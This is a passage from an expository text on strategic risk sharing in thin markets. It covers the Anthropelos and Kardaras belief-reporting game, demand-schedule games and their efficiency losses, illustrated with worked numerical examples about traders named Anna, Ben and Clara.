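Anthropelos and Kardaras prove that the game has a Nash equilibrium for any number of traders. They start from any list of the cash amounts z_i, compute the securities it implies, and use the traders' gains from those securities to calculate a new list. This procedure is continuous and its results stay within a certain bounded region, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem there is a list in the region that the procedure returns unchanged. Any such list gives a Nash equilibrium. The proof relies on exponential utility but assumes nothing about the number of states or the shape of the risks.

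With two traders the equilibrium is also unique. Only one number, z_0, remains to be found. Raising z_0 increases Anna's payoff in every state and strictly raises the price of her deal, even after allowing for the change in the pricing measure, so the price is zero for at most one value of z_0.

With three traders, finding an equilibrium means finding two numbers that make two prices zero, so an argument about a single rising curve is no longer enough to prove that the equilibrium is unique. Whether it is unique was still an open question when Anthropelos and Kardaras's article appeared in a journal in 2017, though they found only one equilibrium in every simulation they ran. In the simulation they describe, three equally risk-tolerant traders have beliefs that differ along correlated normal variables, and the only solution found has z values of about 0.14, −0.7 and 0.56.

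No proof or counterexample for three or more traders seems to have appeared since, so the evidence for uniqueness in the belief-reporting game is still numerical. Later results on uniqueness concern other games. In *Price Impact Under Heterogeneous Beliefs and Restricted Participation*, Anthropelos and Kardaras (2018) prove that the equilibrium is unique when traders with different beliefs account for their price impact and some cannot trade every security. Anthropelos and colleagues give sufficient conditions for uniqueness when traders submit demand schedules. The older mean-variance game has a unique equilibrium for any number of traders, but its demand functions are linear, which makes the problem easier.

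Even with two traders, the uniqueness of the equilibrium depends on what they can misreport. Leonid Hurwicz showed in 1979 that if two people trading two goods can misstate their preferences freely, the competitive rule has a large set of Nash equilibria, some far from the competitive outcome. Claims on drought and no drought are two such goods. In the belief-reporting game, Ben can shift his demand curve by changing the probability he reports, but he cannot alter its shape, because his risk tolerance is known and everyone takes his utility to be exponential. If he could also pretend to be more cautious than he is, the equilibrium might be different or no longer unique.

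### Bounded securities

Each trader's best response limits his loss in any state to δ_-i. If all traders respond strategically, their gains are limited too, since one trader can receive only what the others pay. With n + 1 traders,

−δ_-i < C_i < (n − 1)δ + δ_i

For two traders, this means Anna can't lose more than Ben's risk tolerance or win more than her own. If only Anna is strategic, her losses are still limited, but her winnings may be unlimited because honest traders will promise to pay any amount in a state they consider unlikely enough.

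The rainfall contract, for which Anna forecasts a mean of β and Ben −β, shows how much difference the limits make. Its competitive version pays her βX, where X is the deviation from average in standard deviations, and has no bounds. In the Nash equilibrium z_0 is zero by symmetry, and the contract satisfies

C_0 + ½ log[(1 + C_0)/(1 − C_0)] = βX

When rainfall is close to average, Anna receives about half the competitive payment. As the deviation grows, the payment levels off below €100,000. With β = 1 and rainfall two standard deviations above average, she receives €82,600 instead of €200,000. With β = 3 and rainfall two standard deviations below average, she pays Ben just under €100,000 instead of €600,000. As β increases without limit, the contract approaches a simple bet that pays €100,000 to Anna if rainfall is above average and to Ben if it is below.

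Anthropelos and Kardaras point out that limited liability is common in real contracts, and they count it as a strength of their model that limited liability arises without being assumed. But real contracts usually limit a party's losses because the party could not pay more or because the law protects it. In the game, the limit on Anna's losses is Ben's risk tolerance, regardless of her own wealth. If Ben's tolerance were €10 million, she could owe him millions that she does not have.

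The limits also loosen as the market grows. If three traders each have a risk tolerance of €100,000, each can lose up to €200,000 and win up to €400,000. The limits do not depend on beliefs or endowments.

### How far reports can stray from the truth

Since the rules allow any report, one might worry that the equilibrium relies on absurd ones. Anthropelos and Kardaras show that it can't rely on reports that deny what a trader thinks likely. By the reporting rule, the ratio of a trader's true probability to his reported one is 1 + C_i/δ_-i divided by its average under his report. That average is at least one, because the rule gives him a deal that would be worth having if his report were true, and such a deal must have a positive expected payoff. The ratio is therefore at most 1 + C_i/δ_-i. Inserting the upper limit on C_i gives

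dP_i/dR_i ≤ n/λ_-i

The relative entropy H(P_i|R_i) is therefore at most log(n/λ_-i). Like the limits on securities, this bound does not depend on the traders' beliefs.

For Anna and Ben, n is 1 and λ_-i is one half, so neither can report a probability of drought or of no drought that is less than half of what they believe it to be. Anna believes the chance of no drought is 80 percent, so she must report between 40 and 90 percent. Ben believes it is 40 percent, so he must report between 20 and 70 percent. Their reports of 71.3 and 50.6 percent are well inside these ranges.

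On this basis Anthropelos and Kardaras conclude that reports do not deviate far from the truth, which is fair for likely events but not for rare ones. The bound stops a trader from understating a probability by more than a fixed factor, but he can still overstate one enormously. In the rainfall bet with β = 3, Anna thinks there is less than one chance in three million that the summer will be at least two standard deviations drier than average. Under the reporting rule, she overstates that chance by a factor of more than 10,000. She does so because she has promised Ben almost €100,000 if it happens, and reporting her true belief would lower the price she gets for the promise.

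Anthropelos and Kardaras also remark that the traders never all overstate, or all understate, the likelihood of the same event. But their inequalities rule out only a shared understatement. In the rainfall bet, for example, Anna and Ben both overstate the chance of a nearly average summer, because each shifts some probability towards what the other believes.

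## How much the reporting game loses, and who gains

In the Nash equilibrium of their bet, Anna gains €6,500 and Ben €7,100, compared with €8,600 and €9,800 if both report their beliefs honestly. Their total gain falls from €18,400 to €13,600, an efficiency loss of €4,800, or 26 percent of the competitive gain. Both would be better off if both were honest, but either would gain less by being honest alone. If only Ben were honest, Anna's best response would reduce his gain to €4,300.

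Anthropelos and Kardaras derive a formula for the loss from the equilibrium conditions:

efficiency loss = −δ log E_Q[(1 + C_0/δ_-0)^λ_0 × (1 + C_1/δ_-1)^λ_1 × …]

Here Q is the pricing measure in the game and the C_i are the deals. For Anna and Ben the product is √(1 − C_0²), which equals 0.985 without a drought and 0.962 with one. Its average under Q is 0.9763, and −2 log 0.9763 = 0.048, or €4,800.

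The product is a geometric mean, so it can't exceed the corresponding arithmetic mean, whose expectation is one because every deal has a price of zero. The loss is therefore positive whenever anyone trades. The formula also contains no beliefs, so an outsider who knew that the traders were in this equilibrium could calculate the loss from their deals, prices and risk tolerances alone.

### Half the trade and three quarters of the gain

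Anna and Ben trade 44,400 claims in the reporting game, instead of the 89,600 they would trade as price-takers. When Anna has bought x claims, the value she places on one more, measured in log-odds, has fallen by x/δ_0, and the value Ben places on it has risen by x/δ_1. Price-takers trade until these two values are equal, but in the game the two traders stop about halfway.

In the game, Anna stops buying while her valuation is still above the price, because her purchases raise the price. The difference is roughly x/δ_1 in log-odds, since Ben's risk tolerance determines how fast the price rises as she buys. Ben stops selling while his valuation is about x/δ_0 below the price. The remaining gap between their valuations is therefore about x/δ_0 + x/δ_1, which is about as much as their trade has closed. At the end, Anna would value another claim at 72 cents and Ben at 51.

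Half the trade yields about three quarters of the gain. The gap between the two valuations shrinks roughly linearly as trade increases, so the total gain is the area of a triangle. The gain lost from the missing half of the trade is a smaller triangle with half the base and half the height, so it has a quarter of the area.

Anthropelos and Kardaras prove that the fraction tends to exactly one half as both traders approach risk neutrality, with the ratio of their risk tolerances fixed. The proof assumes that the traders' beliefs converge in this limit. The deal then stays about the same size while the risk tolerances grow, so the approximations above become exact. Anthropelos and Kardaras regard the result as evidence that strategic behaviour causes inefficiency, but the money at stake shrinks to zero in the same limit.

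For example, when Ben insures his crop and he and Anna each have a risk tolerance of €100,000, he buys 34,400 drought securities instead of the competitive 69,300, and they lose €2,700 of a possible €10,500 gain. If each has a tolerance of €1 million, he still buys about half the competitive amount, but they lose only about €200 of a possible €800. In their bet, by contrast, the same rise in tolerance multiplies every amount by ten, including the loss, which reaches €48,000.

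The halfway point also arises in a game that Anthropelos and colleagues study, where two traders with the same belief choose how strongly their demand responds to price. Except in extreme cases, each trader's exposure to market risk ends up exactly midway between its initial level and the competitive one.

### Large disagreements

When traders disagree strongly, the loss is much larger than a quarter. In the rainfall bet, Anna's forecast is β standard deviations above average and Ben's is β below. Solving the equilibrium equation numerically gives the following gains.

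| β | Each trader's competitive gain | Each trader's gain in the game | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | €12,500 | €9,200 | 27% |
| 1 | €50,000 | €33,600 | 33% |
| 2 | €200,000 | €84,700 | 58% |
| 3 | €450,000 | €98,900 | 78% |

The competitive gain, β²/2, has no upper limit, but each trader's gain in the game approaches 1, or €100,000, as β grows. The game's contract never pays more than €100,000, so neither trader can value it above that. At β = 3, each trader is almost certain of collecting nearly the full amount.

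At β = 3, nearly all of the inefficiency that Anthropelos and Kardaras call "tremendous" comes from the limit on payments. No contract with the same limit could give either trader more than €100,000, so the game achieves at least 98 percent of what such contracts allow. How much of the shortfall is waste therefore depends on whether the traders could have made larger payments. If Anna could never have paid Ben more than €100,000, a fair benchmark would include that limit, and strategic behaviour would have cost them very little.

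### More than two traders

For a larger market, the loss can be estimated from Anthropelos and Kardaras's equation for the equilibrium securities. Suppose there are N traders who each have risk tolerance d and whose disagreements are small. The others' combined tolerance is then (N − 1)d, and log(1 + C_i/δ_-i) is approximately C_i/((N − 1)d). The weighted average of these logarithms, K, is approximately zero because the deals sum to zero. The equation becomes

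C_i + C_i/(N − 1) = C_i* + z_i

The cash amounts z_i are no larger than the gains from trade, which are proportional to the square of the disagreement. The deals are proportional to the disagreement itself, so when it is small we can ignore z_i. This leaves

C_i = ((N − 1)/N) × C_i*

Each trader therefore misses 1/N of his competitive deal, C_i*. For small deals, the competitive gain is about Var(C_i*)/2d, where Var is the variance, and the loss is about Var(C_i*/N)/2d. Variance scales with the square of the deal's size, so the traders lose 1/N² of the gain.

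| Equally risk-tolerant traders | Share of competitive trade | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 67% | 11% |
| 5 | 80% | 4% |
| 10 | 90% | 1% |

The approximation works well for the bet between Ben and the two fund managers, Anna and Clara, even though their disagreement is not small. They gain €21,400 of a possible €23,900, a loss of just under 11 percent. The result holds even if there are several equilibria, because the limits on z_i apply in all of them.

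By this estimate, a market needs only about ten similar traders for the competitive equilibrium to be a good approximation. But the estimate assumes equal risk tolerances, and the number of traders is a less reliable guide when one of them can bear far more risk than the rest.

### How the loss is divided

The efficiency loss is the sum of the traders' individual losses, but some traders may gain. The derivation of the loss showed that a trader's certainty equivalent changes by what his deal would cost at competitive prices minus his part of the efficiency loss, δ_i H(Q*|Q_i), where Q_i is his own valuation of each state after trading.

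In the original bet, the game lowers the price of a claim by about half a cent. This saves Anna about €250 on her 44,400 claims and costs Ben the same. Her share of the waste is €2,300 and his is €2,500, so compared with the competitive equilibrium, she is €2,100 worse off and he is €2,700 worse off.

The change in price can matter much more when the traders' risk tolerances differ. Anthropelos and Kardaras show that the pricing measure in the game is a weighted average of the Q_i. With two traders, the weight on each trader's valuation is the other's share of total risk tolerance. If Anna is much more risk-tolerant than Ben, the price is close to what one more claim is worth to him, so she buys claims for much less than they are worth to her.

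Anna has the advantage because she can move the price more than Ben can. Ben's risk tolerance is low, so he wants a noticeably higher price for each additional claim he sells, and Anna can keep the price down by buying less. She would buy many more claims if the price fell slightly, so Ben can't raise it much by selling less.

### A nearly risk-neutral trader

Anthropelos and Kardaras examine the limit in which Anna's risk tolerance becomes infinite while Ben's stays fixed. They assume that the relative entropy of her belief with respect to his is finite. In the competitive equilibrium, Ben then receives nearly the whole gain, δ_1H(P_0|P_1). In the game, Anna gains a positive amount and Ben loses that amount and more:

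Anna's change = Var_Q(C_0)/δ_1

Ben's change = −Var_Q(C_0)/δ_1 − δ_1H(P_0|Q)

The last term is the efficiency loss, and Ben bears all of it. These results hold for any beliefs and endowments that give the traders a reason to trade.

In the limit, Ben reports his true belief, because misreporting would no longer affect the price. Anna reports a 60.3 percent chance of no drought, although she believes it is 80 percent. Her report in effect sets the price at 60.3 cents, and Ben chooses to sell her 82,300 claims at that price. He would have sold 179,200 at the competitive price of 80 cents. Anna expects to make 19.7 cents on each claim, or €16,200 in total. Ben's gain falls from €33,500 to €8,300. Of the amount he loses, €16,200 goes to Anna and about €8,900 is waste.

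In the game, Anna takes less risk than in the competitive equilibrium, where she would hold more than twice as many claims, and she profits from the better price. Anthropelos and Kardaras's explanation that risk-tolerant traders gain by accepting more risk in return for more cash is therefore misleading as a comparison with the competitive equilibrium.

A trader who needs insurance loses in the same way. Suppose Ben has his crop and agrees with Anna that the chance of drought is 20 percent. If Anna is nearly risk-neutral, Ben can insure the whole crop in the competitive equilibrium at 20 cents per drought security, and he gains €19,300. In the game he pays 34.5 cents and covers only 46 percent of his possible loss. Anna makes €9,300, Ben keeps €4,900 and the remaining €5,100 is lost.

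### Who prefers a thin market

These results describe a limit, so they do not show how much more risk-tolerant Anna must be before she prefers the game. The table gives the gains from the bet when Ben's tolerance is €100,000 and Anna's varies.

| Anna's risk tolerance | Anna, competitive | Anna, game | Ben, competitive | Ben, game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100,000 | €8,600 | €6,500 | €9,800 | €7,100 |
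| €200,000 | €7,000 | €9,500 | €16,900 | €8,200 |
| €500,000 | €4,000 | €12,700 | €25,000 | €8,600 |
| Without limit | €0 | €16,200 | €33,500 | €8,300 |

Anna already prefers the game to the competitive market when her risk tolerance is about 1.4 times Ben's. In a competitive market, Ben would receive most of the benefit of a more risk-tolerant partner, but in the game his gain hardly changes and Anna gets almost all of the increase.

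For small disagreements, we can work out the threshold from the same equilibrium conditions. Let V be the variance of the competitive deal, so that Anna's competitive gain is about V/2δ_0. The game halves the deal, which costs her V/8δ_0. The change in prices is worth (V/4)(1/δ_1 − 1/δ_0) to her. Adding these two effects gives

Anna's change = (V/4) × (1/δ_1 − 3/(2δ_0))

This is positive if her risk tolerance is more than one and a half times Ben's. As her tolerance grows without limit, her share approaches half of the competitive gain, Ben's approaches a quarter, and the remaining quarter is lost. The bet and crop insurance examples both come close to this division.

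Anthropelos and Kardaras conclude that sufficiently risk-tolerant traders prefer thin markets. Anthropelos reaches the same conclusion for two mean-variance traders who misreport their endowments, and calls those who benefit "predatory traders". But in an example where traders can choose only how much of their true endowment to share, he finds that the more risk-tolerant trader no longer reliably has an advantage. Whether risk-tolerant traders prefer thin markets therefore also depends on what traders can misreport.

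It also depends on Anna and Ben being unable to agree on something better. In the limiting case of the bet, Ben loses €25,100 from the game, while Anna gains only €16,200. If both could commit in advance to reporting honestly, Ben could pay Anna €20,000 to make that commitment, and both would be better off than in the game.

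## Markets in which traders submit demand schedules

In many markets, each trader submits a demand schedule instead of reporting her beliefs. The schedule states how many contracts she would buy or sell at every possible price, and the market operator picks the price at which purchases equal sales. In 1989 Albert Kyle built a model in which traders choose their schedules knowing that their own orders move the price. Dimitri Vayanos applied the approach to risk sharing in 1999, and Marzena Rostek and Marek Weretka later used it to study thin markets.

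### Beliefs and endowments in one number

The standard version assumes that all payoffs are normally distributed. Take a rainfall contract that pays its buyer €1 for each standard deviation by which next summer's rainfall exceeds the average, and costs him €1 for each standard deviation of shortfall. If trader i buys x contracts at price p, his certainty equivalent rises by

x(m_i − p) − σ²x²/(2δ_i), where m_i = μ_i − c_i/δ_i

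Here μ_i is the payoff trader i expects from one contract, σ² is the variance of that payoff, and c_i is its covariance with his endowment. m_i is the value per contract he places on a first small purchase.

A trader's belief about the mean and his endowment affect his trading only through m_i. Suppose Ben's risk tolerance is €100,000. If he has no crop and expects rainfall half a standard deviation below average, m_i is −50 cents. It is also −50 cents if he expects average rainfall but has a crop that earns €50,000 more for each standard deviation of rain. His demand at any given price is the same in both cases. Disagreement about the variance, by contrast, changes how strongly a trader's demand responds to the price.

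### Three or more equal traders

Suppose N traders have the same risk tolerance δ and agree on the variance. After buying x contracts, a trader values one more at m_i − σ²x/δ. A price-taker buys until this equals the price. A trader who knows that each contract she buys raises the price by Λ also counts the extra she pays on all the others, so one more contract costs her p + Λx. Setting cost equal to value gives

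x = b(m_i − p), where b = 1/(σ²/δ + Λ)

The slope b is the number of contracts by which her demand falls when the price rises by one euro. It also determines everyone else's price impact. If she wants one more contract, the other N − 1 traders must together sell one more, and they do so only if the price rises by 1/((N − 1)b). In equilibrium this must equal the Λ that she assumed. Substituting it into the formula for b gives

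b = ((N − 2)/(N − 1)) × δ/σ²

A price-taker's slope would be δ/σ². Each trader therefore offers to trade only (N − 2)/(N − 1) of the competitive amount at every price. All the schedules shrink in the same proportion, so the price is still the average of the m_i, as in the competitive equilibrium. The traders forgo 1/(N − 1) of the competitive trade. The lost gain grows with the square of the forgone trade, so they lose 1/(N − 1)² of the competitive gain from trade.

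For example, let Anna expect rainfall half a standard deviation above average, Ben half a standard deviation below, and Clara exactly average. Each has a risk tolerance of €100,000, the variance is one, and nobody has a crop. If they took prices as given, Anna would buy 50,000 contracts from Ben at a price of zero, and each of the two would gain €12,500. In the Nash equilibrium Anna buys only 25,000. Buying 10,000 more would raise the price of all her contracts by 10 cents, so one more contract would cost her 25 cents, which is what it is worth to her.

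Clara neither buys nor sells at that price, but her schedule matters because she would trade if the price moved. Adding more traders like her leaves the competitive outcome unchanged and makes the strategic market more efficient.

| Traders | Share of competitive trade | Contracts Anna buys | Share of gain lost | Efficiency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 25,000 | 25% | €6,250 |
| 5 | 75% | 37,500 | 6.25% | €1,560 |
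| 20 | 95% | 47,400 | 0.3% | €70 |

With the same number of traders, the reporting game loses less, about 1/N² of the gain. In that game, a trader can shift her demand but can't make it less responsive to the price. With demand schedules she can do both, and making her own schedule less responsive increases everyone else's price impact, so they hold back further.

In the schedule game, however, traders need to know less about each other's beliefs. Anna's schedule is her best choice whatever Ben and Clara forecast, because a different forecast would shift their schedules but not change how far her order moves the price. As Anthropelos and Kardaras point out, traders can therefore keep the sizes of their endowments and their beliefs about average payoffs private. Anna does need to know her price impact, which depends on the others' risk tolerances and on how variable they think rainfall is.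 She might learn it from earlier trading, but the model has only one round.

### Why two traders cannot trade

For N = 2 the formula gives a slope of zero. Suppose Anna and Ben start with honest schedules and repeatedly adjust to each other's latest one. As a share of the honest slope, their slopes fall from 1 to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on towards zero. Each always responds with a smaller slope than the other's last one, so no pair of schedules that leads to trade is stable.

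With three equal traders, the same process gives 1, 2/3, 4/7, 8/15 and 16/31, a sequence that approaches one half. If one trader becomes less responsive, another still supplies some of the contracts that the third wants, which stops the collapse.

People do make deals in pairs, so the result shows that this game describes bilateral bargaining poorly. Real bargaining between two traders probably limits what they can misstate, as the reporting game does by making risk tolerances public. An earlier model by Rostek and Weretka, in which traders have private valuations of the securities, also has an equilibrium with two traders.

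### Choosing only the level or only the slope

Anthropelos requires each trader to report the true slope of her demand schedule but lets her choose its level, which amounts to letting her misreport her endowment or her belief about the mean. She looks at the others' total demand, finds the market-clearing price that suits her best, and submits the schedule that produces it. Because the schedules are straight lines, everyone can infer a whole schedule from the quantities at two prices.

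Under this rule, traders misreport different beliefs much as they misreport different endowments. Anthropelos shows that disagreement need not increase the advantage of a very risk-tolerant trader, even though it gives her more to exploit. If the others on average think highly of the securities she wants to buy, they charge her more, and her gain falls. But a trader who is risk-tolerant enough still does better than she would under competition. The same is true if the market includes noise traders, who sell a fixed amount of risk at any price. The risk-tolerant trader then buys less of that risk than she would as a price-taker.

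Anthropelos and colleagues make the opposite assumption. Their traders share a belief and know one another's exposure to the risks in the market, but risk tolerance is private, so each trader chooses only the slope. The slope reveals the risk tolerance that a trader acts as if he had. With two traders, outside extreme cases, it is

δ_i × 2λ_j/(λ_j + s_j)

where j is the other trader, λ_j is j's share of their total risk tolerance, and s_j is the share of their total risk that j holds before trading.

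Suppose Ben's crop income is normally distributed with a standard deviation of €100,000. Anna has no risk of her own, each has a risk tolerance of €100,000, and they can trade claims on the crop. Ben then acts as if his tolerance were €200,000, and Anna as if hers were €67,000. Everyone knows that Ben has a large risk to sell, but by appearing willing to keep it, he lowers the premium Anna can ask. Anna appears more cautious than she is to raise the premium.

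If Anna and Ben were price-takers, they would split the crop risk equally. Ben would pay Anna a premium of €25,000, and each would gain €12,500. In the slope game, Ben passes only a quarter of the risk to Anna and pays her €9,400. He still gains €12,500, but Anna gains only €6,250, so she bears the whole efficiency loss.

With equal risk tolerances, Ben breaks even in this way when he starts with all of the risk. He does better than under competition if he starts with more than the total, which can happen when Anna's business offsets part of his crop risk. For instance, if Ben holds 125 percent of the total and Anna minus 25 percent, Ben gains €31,600 and Anna gains €10,500, whereas each would gain €28,100 under competition. If Ben starts with 150 percent or more, he acts as if he were risk-neutral and pays no premium. Anna accepts this because the trade rids her of a risk too.

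Anthropelos and colleagues find that high risk tolerance is the other source of advantage. Suppose Anna has no risk of her own and is almost risk-neutral. Under competition, she would insure Ben's whole crop at almost no premium, leaving him €50,000 better off. In the slope game, she acts as if her tolerance were only €200,000, takes half the risk and earns €12,500. Ben gains €25,000, and the remaining €12,500 of the competitive gain is lost. The reporting game would give Anna about half of the competitive gain and Ben about a quarter, so Ben does much better in the slope game, where traders can misstate their risk tolerance but not their risks.

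Missing securities reduce these differences. If Ben and Anna can trade only an index whose correlation with the crop is 0.8, every gain and loss in the slope game is 64 percent as large. With equal tolerances, Anna's shortfall relative to competition falls from €6,250 to €4,000. Anthropelos and colleagues conclude that incomplete markets reduce total efficiency but also make strategic behaviour matter less to each trader.

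The table compares the three rules when traders have equal risk tolerances and Ben holds the only risk.

| What traders can choose | Two traders: share of competitive trade | Two traders: share of gain lost | Three traders: share of competitive trade | Three traders: share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level only | 50% | 25% | 67% | 11% |
| Slope only | 50% | 25% | 63% | 13% |
| Whole schedule | 0% | 100% | 50% | 25% |

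To predict how efficient a thin market is, an economist therefore has to know which facts about each trader the others can check. If a bank's portfolio is public but its risk tolerance isn't, the slope game is the natural model.

Anthropelos and colleagues prove that the slope game with more than two traders has exactly one equilibrium if at most one trader starts with more than the total risk. They conjecture that the result holds without this condition. The condition excludes some markets with four traders, such as one in which two traders each start with twice the total risk, one starts with none and one starts with minus three times the total.

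### Different beliefs about variances and correlations

In *Price Impact Under Heterogeneous Beliefs and Restricted Participation*, Anthropelos and Kardaras return to the game in which traders choose the whole schedule. Traders may have different risk tolerances and endowments, and may disagree about the securities' expected payoffs, variances and correlations. Some may also be unable to trade certain securities. For example, mutual funds often can't hold particular kinds of bonds, and American banks can't trade some derivatives for their own profit.

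For one security, and for many if traders agree on the variances and correlations, a simple equation describes how much each trader holds back. Trader i behaves like a price-taker with a smaller risk tolerance η_i, which satisfies

1/η_i = 1/δ_i + 1/η_-i

where η_-i is the total of the other traders' η. The last term reflects trader i's price impact. If Anna's risk tolerance is €500,000 and Ben's and Clara's are €100,000 each, Anna acts as if hers were €99,000, and the other two as if theirs were €62,000. Anna holds back far more, because she is big relative to the people she trades with.

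A trader who thinks a security's variance is twice as high demands half as much of it, just as he would if his risk tolerance were halved. With several securities, each trader's slope becomes a matrix, because the price of one security affects his demand for the others. The equilibrium condition has the same form as the equation above.

Anthropelos and Kardaras prove that there is exactly one such equilibrium whenever at least three traders can trade each security, and none if some security has only two. Their proof also shows how to compute it. If we start with any slopes and repeatedly replace them with each trader's best response, they always converge to the equilibrium, as they did for three equal traders above.

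The case of equal traders shows why there is only one equilibrium. Plotted against the common slope of the others, a trader's best response is a concave curve that rises from zero. With three traders, the curve starts steeper than the 45-degree line, so it crosses that line exactly once. With two, it starts as steep as the line and then stays below it. The general proof uses the same concavity property for matrices.

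Beliefs about average payoffs and endowments do not appear in the condition for the slopes, so they affect how much people trade but not their price impact. Beliefs about risk affect both. If one trader comes to think rainfall is more variable, his demand becomes less responsive and everyone's price impact rises, even in securities he can't trade.

Disagreement about correlations alone can also create trade. Two farmers with identical crops and identical forecasts of average rainfall will trade a rainfall contract if they disagree about how much their crops depend on rain.

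Some results that hold when traders agree about risk fail when they disagree. Semyon Malamud and Rostek showed in 2017 that when traders agree, a more risk-tolerant trader always has the greater price impact. Anthropelos and Kardaras construct a market with two securities and three traders in which one trader considers every portfolio less risky than another does, but for some portfolios does not have the greater price impact.

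Suppose a regulator bars Anna from trading a temperature contract but leaves her free to trade a rainfall contract. If everyone agrees on the variances and correlations, the price of the rainfall contract doesn't change, even though temperature and rainfall are correlated.

The proof for a competitive market is short. Each trader adjusts his holdings until the covariance of his whole purchase with rainfall equals δ_i(m_i − p), where m_i and p refer to the rainfall contract. All the purchases sum to zero, so if traders agree on correlations, these covariances also sum to zero. The price is therefore the average of the m_i weighted by risk tolerance, whatever restrictions apply to the temperature contract. Anthropelos and Kardaras prove the same result for the thin market, with the weights η_i in place of the risk tolerances. They regard the price's independence from these restrictions as a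 defect of models that assume agreement, and it disappears once traders disagree about risk.

### When a restriction raises the total gain

Anthropelos and Kardaras show that barring a trader from a security can increase the total gain in a thin market. This cannot happen in the competitive model, because the unrestricted equilibrium already has the largest total gain.

Their example has two securities and four traders with equal risk tolerances. Suppose the securities are rainfall contracts for the north and the south. Three traders are identical and think rainfall in the two regions is unrelated. The fourth, Anna, agrees with them about the variances but believes the correlation is 0.5. Anna values her first northern contract at 60 cents and her first southern one at 20 cents, while the others value both at nothing. The table applies their formulas to these numbers, with each risk tolerance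 at €100,000.

| | Anna may trade only the north | Anna may trade both |
|---|---|---|
| Northern contracts Anna buys | 30,000 | 29,600 |
| Southern contracts Anna buys | 0 | 1,800 |
| Anna's gain | €9,000 | €9,074 |
| Total gain of the other three | €3,000 | €2,925 |
| Total gain in the thin market | €12,000 | €11,999 |
| Total gain if all took prices as given | €13,500 | €13,527 |

Because of her price impact, Anna buys too few northern contracts. If the regulator lets her into the southern market, she buys a few contracts there. She thinks the two regions tend to be wet together, so the southern contracts partly duplicate the northern ones, and she cuts her northern purchases slightly. This worsens the shortfall, and the loss is a little larger than the benefit of the southern trade. Price-takers do not have this problem. In a competitive market, Anna would buy about 45,000 northern contracts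 and would then want to sell southern ones to reduce her risk.

Anthropelos and Kardaras prove that in this example Anna's own price impact is lower when she can trade both securities, so the lower total can't be due to her having more market power.

Anthropelos and Kardaras also show that for any correlation between −0.85 and 0.85 other than zero, the restriction is beneficial under some set of valuations. But the gain is tiny, about one euro in €12,000 in the table and, by their formulas, only about 0.02 percent with the most favourable valuations and correlation. They conclude that a regulator should take care before lifting restrictions in a thin market, and would do better to make the market more competitive. Increasing competition is sound advice, since price-taking would add more than €1,500 to the total here. The example gives hardly any reason to keep a restriction, though the effects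 might be larger in markets that nobody has yet analysed.

### When price-taking is a good approximation

If traders are equally risk-tolerant, the share of the gain lost is 1/(N − 1)², so doubling the number of traders cuts it to roughly a quarter. With twenty traders, the share is about 0.3%. The loss in euros can fall more slowly, because the total gain grows in proportion to N if each new trader brings a risk of his own to share. The total loss then falls roughly in proportion to 1/N.

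Having many traders does not necessarily bring the market close to the Arrow-Debreu equilibrium if one of them stays large. Suppose Anna is almost risk-neutral and the others are all alike, so the only gains come from trade with her. In the equation for η, her term 1/δ_i vanishes, so she acts as if her risk tolerance equalled the combined η of all the others. The price then settles halfway between her valuation and theirs, whereas in the Arrow-Debreu equilibrium it would settle at hers.

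| Traders | Share of gain lost if all are equal | Share lost if one is almost risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 44% |
| 5 | 6.25% | 33% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 26% |

The loss never falls below 25 percent, however many small traders join. The small traders behave almost like price-takers, but Anna still buys only about half of the competitive amount to keep the price in her favour. She receives about half of the competitive gain, and the small traders share a quarter. Anthropelos and Kardaras prove more generally that a trader who can trade every security and is close enough to risk-neutral prefers the thin market to the competitive one, as long as she trades at all.

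Intermediate cases follow from the same equation. If Anna has a share λ of the total risk tolerance and a crowd of very small traders has the rest, trade between her and the crowd falls short of the competitive level by a fraction λ/(1 + λ), and the share of the gain lost is the square of that fraction. If she has half of the total risk tolerance, 11 percent of the gain is lost, and if she has a tenth, less than 1 percent is lost. The largest trader's share of the total risk tolerance therefore indicates whether price-taking is a reasonable assumption.

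These rates apply to traders who openly disagree and do not revise their beliefs when they see the price. If some traders know more about the payoff, the others may try to infer it from the price and trade less for fear of dealing with someone better informed. Such a market can remain imperfectly competitive even when uninformed traders can enter freely.

### Trading more than once

In all of these games, traders who stop short of the competitive amount lose the remaining gain for good. In a real market, they can usually trade again the next day. They therefore have an incentive to split a large order into small pieces to move the price less, and part of the loss from price impact then comes from delay. *Dynamic Trading* models traders who weigh price impact against delay, and notes that they may trade either to share risk or to act on a different belief.

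*Price Impact and Transaction Costs* (Anthropelos and Stefanakis, 2025) studies investors with different hedging needs who trade continuously, take their price impact into account and pay a cost that rises with the square of their trading. In this model, the costs do not change equilibrium returns if the investors are equally risk-averse and there are no noise traders. With noise traders, the costs do change returns, and price impact makes the effect stronger. The result without noise traders resembles the one for equal traders in a single round, where holding back reduces trade but does not change the price.

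*High-Frequency Analysis of a Trading Game with Transient Price Impact* (Nutz and Prosperi, 2025) studies risk-neutral traders who must sell their holdings by a deadline, in a market where each order's effect on the price gradually fades. As the trading dates get closer together, the equilibrium strategies oscillate without converging, unless each order also carries a small extra cost. The traders neither share risk nor hold different beliefs, so the model does not show how much of the competitive gain repeated trading would recover.

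### Laboratory markets

Experimenters can calculate competitive prices in advance when they give people known risks and pay them according to what their securities turn out to be worth. Peter Bossaerts and Charles Plott ran markets of this kind with two risky securities and a riskless one. In the thin markets they reported on in 2002, prices moved slowly and steadily towards the competitive pattern but stopped before reaching it. Bossaerts and Plott suspected that participants hesitated to trade because so few others were in the market.

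In much larger markets, reported in 2004, prices approached the competitive pattern quickly, although participants lacked the information to work it out for themselves.

Bossaerts and Plott found that prices sometimes deviated from the pattern again in their first set of large markets. They thought some participants doubted that the random draws were independent across periods. When they drew outcomes without replacement in new sessions, the deviations disappeared. Participants may therefore have held different beliefs even though the experimenters had told them how the draws worked.

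These experiments support the idea that larger markets come closer to competitive prices, but they are a weak test of efficiency. In the schedule game, three equally risk-tolerant traders reach exactly the competitive price but trade only half the competitive amount. To test the predicted loss of 1/(N − 1)², an experimenter would have to vary the number of traders, N, while holding their risks fixed, and measure how much risk they exchange.

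## Markets in which one side sets the terms, and procedures built to be efficient

Everyone moves at the same time in the reporting and schedule games. But in reinsurance, where insurers buy cover for their own losses, the reinsurer often quotes its prices first, and the insurers then decide how much to buy. Actuaries call the outcome a Bowley solution, after Arthur Bowley, who in 1928 studied markets with a single buyer and a single seller.

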